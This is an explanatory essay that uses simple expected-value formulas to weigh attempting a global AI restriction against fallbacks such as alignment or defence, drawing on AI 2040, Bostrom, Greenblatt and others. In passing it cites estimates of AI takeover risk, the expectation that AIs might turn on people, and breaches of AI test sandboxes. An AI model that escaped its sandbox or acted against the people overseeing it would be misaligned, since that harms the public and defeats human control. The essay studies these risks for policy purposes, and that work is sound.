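Schneier and MIRI both expect attempts at a worldwide restriction on AI to fail. Schneier concludes that governments should turn to defence, while MIRI campaigns for a treaty anyway. They could agree on the odds and still give opposite advice, because the advice also depends on what happens if nobody tries and on what would be lost by trying and failing.

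### Illustration 1: what the failures do to the odds

Suppose you give a binding rule on AI a 30% chance of holding, meaning that governments would enforce it and developers would mostly obey. Developers then fail to isolate their systems when no rule requires it. How far should you lower your estimate?

Suppose a rule would hold in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, and unenforced isolation fails in 80% of those worlds and 95% of the other 700. Isolation then fails in 240 of the first group and 665 of the second, or 905 in total. A rule would hold in 240 of those 905 worlds, so seeing isolation fail lowers the chance that a rule would hold from 30% to about 27%. The failure is weak evidence because isolation was likely to fail in either case.

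Now suppose governments had required isolation and sent inspectors, and isolation had failed anyway. That would be much more surprising in a world where rules hold, so say the chance of failure is 20% there and 90% elsewhere. Isolation then fails in 60 of the 300 worlds where rules hold and 630 of the 700 where they don't, so the chance that a rule would hold falls to 60 in 690, or about 9%.

The events since 2021 mostly fit the first set of numbers, but anyone who treats them as proof that nobody can restrain AI is using something like the second. The fit isn't perfect. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the unit that enforces this has roughly 36 people,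 and by late August no European authority had said publicly that any company had notified it. A duty that so few people enforce might justify going a little below 27%, but nowhere near 9%.

The breaches may also have changed the odds by frightening people. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026) that sceptics of a deal between the United States and China assume the dangers will stay abstract, but increasingly capable systems could make them visible. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of one proposed deal, judges with low confidence that the alarms are growing at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into an agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is much gloomier, arguing that even a narrow, verified slowdown among the few countries able to build the most capable systems would depend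 on a political capacity to stop, which geopolitics is dismantling.

Ord also thinks people dismiss verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, he says, someone eventually suggested, though not on the first day, sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.

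### Illustration 2: whether to try

Let *p* be the chance that a restriction holds if governments seriously attempt it. Let *f* be the chance of a good outcome from the fallback, which could be aligned AI or better defences. Let *c* be how much the attempt itself lowers the overall chance of a good outcome, for example by leaving less time for the fallback. Assume for now that a restriction that holds always leads to a good outcome.

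If nobody tries, the chance of a good outcome is *f*. If governments try, it is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c*. Trying is therefore better when

*p*(1 − *f*) > *c*.

If a restriction has only a 10% chance of holding and the fallback has a 15% chance of working, attempting the restriction is worthwhile as long as its side effects lower the overall chance of success by less than 8.5 percentage points. If the fallback has a 90% chance of working, the limit is 1 point. So people who are pessimistic about the fallback have more reason to attempt restrictions that will probably fail.

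This matters more than how people interpret the breaches. Someone who puts *p* at 9% and *f* at 15% should accept a loss of more than 7 points, while someone who puts *p* at 27% but *f* at 90% should accept a loss of less than 3.

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends "Plan A", a verified deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, says he and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if such a deal happens. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but considers every alternative worse.

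A restriction that holds is then worth 85%, not 100%, and trying is better when *p*(0.85 − *f*) exceeds *c*. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people, which puts *f* below 50%. If *f* is 40%, trying is better when *c* is below a limit of about 2 to 9 points, depending on *p*. It can therefore make sense to recommend a plan that probably won't happen and might end in disaster if it did. The 5–20% forecast includes futures in which governments never try, so *p* for a serious attempt should be higher.

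The odds of success may be rising. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he was encouraged when 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to the objection that Plan A will never happen, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### What an attempt can cost

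Many arguments against attempting a restriction are arguments that *c* is large. Schneier's claim that controls hamper defenders is one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some can happen even if nobody adopts a pause. If campaigners warn of disaster and none follows, people may stop listening to them. AI companies may also band together defensively and push safety researchers aside.

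The danger depends on who imposes the restrictions. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses its lead to take precautions runs few of these risks, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a tightly enforced international ban could become permanent. The options that gain the most time therefore also tend to have the largest *c*.

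People who want to pause later often worry that an early attempt will use up limited goodwill. *AI pause*, an essay in favour of pausing soon, calls this goodwill "pausing credit" and doubts the argument. The formula can't resolve this because it covers only one attempt. If goodwill runs out, a premature pause lowers *p* for the next attempt. But Ord thinks a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain, in which case starting early would help.

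A deal that collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo expects that if countries stopped just before AI could improve itself and later resumed racing, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, so everything would happen faster. His group proposes ensuring that rivals can destroy any data centres built after the deal. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that destroying them need not kill anyone or start a world war. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but says almost nothing about how the two would make decisions together.

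### Partial success

In the formula, a restriction either holds or fails, but governments might get part of what they wanted. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets writing a scenario in which little of importance happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come first, because they would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. He also expects that slowing the United States would slow China, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

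Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of complete success and a further 30% chance of producing only domestic rules. If those rules make the fallback 10 points more likely to work, they add 3 points to the limit on *c*, raising it from 8.5 to 11.5 when *f* is 15%. But Bostrom warns that incomplete regulation could become safety theatre, with paperwork crowding out useful precautions. If the rules make the fallback 10 points less likely to work, the limit falls to 5.5, so whether partial success is better than none depends on what the rules contain.

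### The value of delay

Under the formula, a treaty that collapses after five years is a failure, even though it gives researchers five more years. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. His intermediate plans rely on the US government securing one to three years, or on a leading company having a head start of two to nine months.

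In his worst case, *f* is 25%. If *p* stays at 10%, the chance of complete success adds 7.5 points. Nine attempts in ten fail, so if a failed attempt still gains enough time to raise *f* by 10 points, that adds another 9 points, which is more than half of the total benefit.

Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people should mostly work on the plans that need less political will, especially inside AI companies. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which is compatible with that conclusion because what governments should attempt is a different question from where one more researcher would be most useful.

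Delay also has costs, and Bostrom tries to calculate when they outweigh the benefits for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the risk of catastrophe starts at *R* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*R*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

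where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is not to wait at all. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, and about four if it halves the risk every year. If it reduces the risk by only 1% a year, they shouldn't wait, because too many of them would die before the delay did much good.

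Counting deaths during the delay changes the decision most for optimists. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 12% of people alive now would die during a five-year delay, so a restriction that held for five years would be worth roughly 88% to them instead of 100%. With *p* at 10% and *f* at 15%, the limit on *c* falls only from 8.5 points to about 7. With *f* at 90%, the restriction isn't worth having even if *c* is zero. The calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept a far longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

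Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, gives other reasons not to wait too long in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms control agreements tend to break down eventually. Each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade. Training also keeps getting cheaper, and the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic accumulates over time. Alexander thinks these reasons allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

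### Abuse of enforcement powers

Some people would oppose a pause even if it held. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that governments probably can't establish a global pause, and that success would be worse than failure because the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent global tyranny too likely. She presents these as separate objections, so better odds of success would not answer the second.

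If a restriction that holds leads to tyranny with probability *q*, the limit on *c* becomes *p*(1 − *q* − *f*). With *q* at 20%, *p* at 10% and *f* at 15%, the limit falls from 8.5 points to 6.5, so the attempt may still be worthwhile. If *f* is 90% instead, the limit is negative. Belrose is right that even a successful pause would do net harm only if *q* is greater than 1 − *f*, so someone who gives the fallback a 15% chance would need to think tyranny more than 85% likely.

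Milder abuses are more probable. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) warns that national security reviews of AI would favour state power over individual rights and innovation, as happened when the US government classified encryption as a weapon. Bostrom says that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where the public would see less of it, and might make a coup easier.

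But the fallback can also end in tyranny. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies race and somehow align their AIs, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Anyone who subtracts the risk of tyranny from the value of a restriction should subtract it from *f* as well. Enforcement might also become more oppressive the longer it lasts. Alexander thinks that once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university's computers, fully preventing that could take measures that look authoritarian, which is another reason he wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a few decades.

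### Conflict

Enforcing a restriction could start a war. Barnett thinks that in extreme cases countries might have to disrupt AI development by military force. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates how much of a rival's AI infrastructure a country would have to destroy and how long this would delay the rival. Bostrom worries that countries might fight because they suspect each other of cheating, even if nobody has cheated.

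Suppose an attempt has a probability *w* of causing a war so destructive that no good outcome is possible, and has no other downsides. Trying is then better only if (1 − *w*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) is greater than *f*. If *p* is 10%, *w* has to be below about 1% when *f* is 90%, but can be as high as 36% when *f* is 15%.

A 36% chance of a ruinous war is an appalling risk to accept, and acting on a confident guess about *f* is most dangerous here. If the pessimist is wrong and *f* is really 50%, the highest acceptable *w* is about 9%, so a pessimist who knows this has good reason to stay well below 36%. The calculation also assumes that the fallback carries no extra risk of war, whereas Kokotajlo ranks a third world war among the main dangers of racing. The relevant risk is the difference between the chance of war with the attempt and without it. Barnett points out that a war between the United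 States and China would make talks about AI nearly impossible and give both countries more reason to speed up, so it could also destroy the chance of trying again.

### What each camp has to believe

Schneier's low estimate of *p* justifies giving up on controls only if *f* or *c* is also high. He recommends defence largely because he sees no alternative, so his case depends on a high *c*, and his evidence for that covers only some controls. Mechanize's founders are more consistent, because they expect full automation to go very well, and so even a small *c* is enough to rule out a restriction that is likely to fail.

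Amodei's argument also depends on *f* being fairly high, at least when careful developers are in front. His rule that the democracies should slow by no more than their lead over China makes sense if *c* is small until the lead is used up and rises sharply after that. Someone who thinks *f* is low even for the most careful developer has much less reason to limit the slowdown to the length of the lead.

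MIRI's position is easiest to understand in the simple model's most extreme case, where a failed attempt ruins the fallback completely. Governments then have a chance *p* of a good outcome if they try and *f* if they don't. So if *p* is greater than *f*, trying is better however much a failed attempt would damage the fallback. MIRI says almost exactly this when it calls policy work very unlikely to succeed but more likely to succeed than anything else it knows of. It could be wrong about either number, but its argument doesn't require optimism about governments.

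In Yudkowsky's 2022 argument, the fallback was a pivotal act by an aligned AI. Someone who prefers that to a worldwide halt has to think the act is more likely to work, even after allowing for the harm Critch expected from planning one. They also have to think that trying for a halt first would ruin the chance of a pivotal act later. If it wouldn't, they should try for the halt and keep the pivotal act in reserve.

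Toner and Dillingham's argument requires the fewest assumptions. Inspections and incident reports cost little compared with a halt, and they could make the fallback safer even if no treaty followed. Someone can support these measures without deciding whether *f* is 15% or 90%. Opponents would have to show that even these measures slow useful work or strengthen the state enough to outweigh what governments would learn.
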